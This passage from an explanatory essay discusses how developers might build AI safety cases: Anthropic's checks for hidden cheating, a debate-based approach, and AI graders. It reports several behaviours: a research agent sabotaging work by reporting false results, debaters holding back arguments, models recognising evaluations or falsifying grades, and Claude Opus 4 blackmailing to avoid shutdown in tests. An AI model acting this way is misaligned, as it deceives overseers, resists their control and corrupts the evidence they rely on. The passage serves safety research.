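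For the third answer, Anthropic took some comfort from two exercises in which its methods caught problems that researchers had planted in trial models. Two successes out of two are weak evidence, since methods that catch only 22 percent of such problems would catch both about one time in 20.

In another check, Anthropic looked for cheating on coding tasks in two ways, first using only the model's reasoning and code comments, then using the full record. The two rates of detected cheating rose and fell together. They would have diverged if the model had learned to hide its cheating, because it would have mentioned cheating less while still doing it.

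The third answer depends on the second, and the second on the first, so they are not three separate assurances. The August 2026 report has the same weakness. According to Mowshowitz, it concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities.

Asking about deception after every claim is still a good habit, and other developers should copy it. They should ask about the model under assessment and about every AI contributor, including any model that graded or summarised the evidence.

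### Debate between AI systems

These checks work only while people can judge whether an AI's work is right. Debate is a proposal for when they can't. Two AI systems argue over a question, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Each system can win by exposing flaws in the other's argument, so in theory honesty becomes the best strategy.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how a developer might build a safety case on this. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would take four steps:

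1. Restrict the agent to work in which a few mistakes can't do much harm. One copy advises researchers but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre.
2. Train the agent through debates in which honest answers earn the most reward.
3. Look for evidence that the debaters are not holding back good arguments.
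4. Continue the debates and the training while the agent is in use, so that its honesty doesn't decline as the work changes.

The developer would then have to defend four claims: that training has brought the debaters close to the point where neither could do better by changing strategy, that at that point the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, that continued training keeps that share below a set limit, and that the setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

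The last claim has a mathematical basis. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause and k the number of decisions before the next retraining. The work is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at risk. If the training objective is also perfect, the total loss over T decisions can grow only in proportion to ρk√T. Four times as many decisions would double this limit and so halve the limit on the average loss per decision.

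Approving a safety case is a high-stakes decision, because one mistaken approval can lead to the release of a dangerous model, and retraining the AI afterwards doesn't undo that. Buhl and colleagues discuss ways to extend the approach to high-stakes decisions, but for now debate seems better suited to the many small judgments that go into a case, such as grades.

The biggest gap is in the third step. Both debaters might avoid a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out, but one of their ideas is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed one continues to do about as well, it probably wasn't holding back. Until such a test works, two debating copies of a model still count as one contributor. The same gap affects the first answer in Anthropic's pilot report, which depends on the assumption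 that holding back during heavy training would be very difficult.

A dishonest debater might also win with an argument whose flaw would take too much computing to find. To prevent this, the sketch relies on a newer form of debate in which one AI breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. In the puzzle example, the smaller claims might be about the tools, the number of attempts and the choice of puzzles.

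Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published this method in June 2025. They proved that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion too much. If they do, the method gives no answer. A missing answer can't make a dangerous system look safe, but the method would be of little use if this happened often.

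The sketch also requires people to reward correct answers reliably. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after seeing a debate between two AI models that had the text. Other experiments found that debate helped less, especially when there were fewer rounds or the debaters knew little more than the judge. Reading comprehension is also very different from deciding whether a model is dangerous.

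Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument for a model's alignment in this way. The later proof strengthens the theory behind the second step but doesn't solve the problem of debaters holding back.

### Which human safeguards carry over

Work is much easier to repeat when AI does it. A developer can have a model regrade every puzzle overnight instead of only a sample, but a copy of the first grader will tend to repeat the same bias.

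Fixed plans may matter even more with AI graders than with people, because a small change in wording can change how an AI grades. When Lynch and colleagues defined "following the instruction" more strictly, Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell from 86 to 7 percent. About three-quarters of its replies then contained no usable grade, mostly because it refused to give one. That is still an improvement, because people can see a refusal and grade the record themselves. The plan should specify the grader's exact version and instructions, and what happens when it refuses.

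Planted faults can also be used with AI authors, and a developer can plant thousands of them. But Anthropic says in the limitations of its August 2026 report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Planted faults should therefore look like ordinary work and appear at unpredictable times.

Penalties work less well on AI authors than on human ones, because a court can't fine a model and a model has no career to protect. A developer can retrain or withdraw the model, but that may not deter it and could give it a reason to hide its bad faith. In extreme test scenarios, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

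Copies do have one advantage over human graders, which is that catching one copy cheating gives the developer reason to recheck everything the model has done. When one human grader cheats, the others may be innocent. If a model falsifies 500 grades and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is over 99 percent.

A single falsification would still go undetected 99 times in 100. If one AI-produced result could change the conclusion by itself, a person should check it by hand and sign for it, because the law can hold that person responsible.
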